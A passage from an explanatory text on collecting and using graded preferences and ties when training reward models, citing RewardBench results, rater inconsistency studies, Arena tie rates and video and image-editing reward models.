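Suppose people can call either answer "slightly better" or "much better", and the threshold between the two grades is a reward difference of 2. For a pair with a true difference of 4, a binary judgement gives 0.018 units of information about the difference and a graded one gives 0.105, about six times as much. Grading helps here because almost everyone picks the same winner, but 12% of people don't call it "much better", and that share is sensitive to the size of the difference. For an exact tie, grading raises the information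 by only 18%, from 0.25 to 0.295.

These figures also show how much extra time a graded answer is worth. If it takes 30% longer than a binary one, asking for it wastes time on near ties but saves a lot of time on clear pairs.

Afsharrad and his co-authors trained reward models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, whose scales have seven levels, with "about equal" in the middle. In one comparison on the benchmark RewardBench, a model trained with grades made 282 errors, 35% fewer than the 433 made by an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Its errors were also 87% smaller on average, but that figure is hard to interpret because the two models' rewards may be on different scales.

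The new method's advantage is less consistent over earlier, simpler ways of using grades, such as giving strong preferences more weight or requiring a larger reward difference for them. Its best version came first in 7 of 12 comparisons across two datasets, three language models and two benchmarks.

*ResponseRank* found a much smaller benefit from grades. Ranking each MultiPref annotator's "clear" preferences above their "slight" ones raised the RewardBench 2 score by 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance. The scale had only two levels, and the method learned nothing extra from two comparisons with the same grade.

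#### Inconsistent use of the scale

Two people may grade the same preference differently, one choosing "much better" and the other "slightly better". Afsharrad and colleagues tested a mild form of this disagreement by moving labels one level along the scale. Even when they moved every label, the average score on RewardBench stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the original labels. Replacing a quarter of the labels with random grades did no visible harm either.

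Learned thresholds can correct for a shift that affects all labels in the same way. They work less well when raters use the scale differently, because the model has one set of thresholds for everyone. *ResponseRank* avoids this problem by comparing grades only within each rater, but this uses less of the data.

### Letting people call a tie

A tie option lets people report that they see no real difference. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined pairs of chatbots on Arena with at least 200 votes that named a winner. The median share of ties was 11.4% across these pairs, and 21.1% among those with a margin of at most 0.1 between the chatbots. Ties therefore give some information about how closely matched two chatbots are, and a system that discards them loses that information.

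How much allowing ties helps settle which option is better depends on what people would do if they couldn't call a tie. Suppose 100 people judge a pair, and 48 choose A, 32 choose B and 20 call a tie. The last column of the table gives the variance divided by the squared gap, per person asked.

| Treatment of the 20 people | Share for A | People needed, relative |
|---|---|---|
| Drop their answers | 60% | 30 |
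| Count half a vote for each side | 58% | 30 |
| Make them choose, and they pick at random | 58% | 38 |
| Make them choose, and they lean 60–40 towards A | 60% | 24 |

Counting ties as half votes shrinks the margins, as *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* warns, but it also reduces the variance, and in this example the two effects cancel almost exactly. The tie option reduces the number of judgements needed by about a fifth if undecided people would otherwise guess, but raises it by a quarter if they have a slight leaning that the option hides.

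#### Training on ties

In reward model training, a tie can be evidence that two rewards should be close, but only if the options really are alike. *SoliReward* (2025), which trains reward models for AI-generated video, uses ties only between two videos that both passed a quality check. This draws the scores of good videos together, which is meant to make the reward model harder to exploit. It leaves out ties between two failed videos because one may be much worse than the other, and treating them as equal would make the model worse at telling good from bad.

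A tie can also hide two opposite preferences. *EditReward* (2025), which covers AI image editing, uses separate ratings for two dimensions of quality. If each image wins on one dimension, the method replaces the tie with two training examples, one favouring each image. Training then ran more smoothly, and accuracy on validation data improved more steadily. In an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with one reward per image, the two examples would have the same effect as half a vote for each image, so any further benefit must come from keeping the dimensions separate.

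People also differ in how readily they call a tie, as in the comparisons of research ideas described earlier. Clearer instructions about when to call a tie may reduce these differences. Offering "both good" and "both bad" as separate answers would also show which ties are safe to train on.
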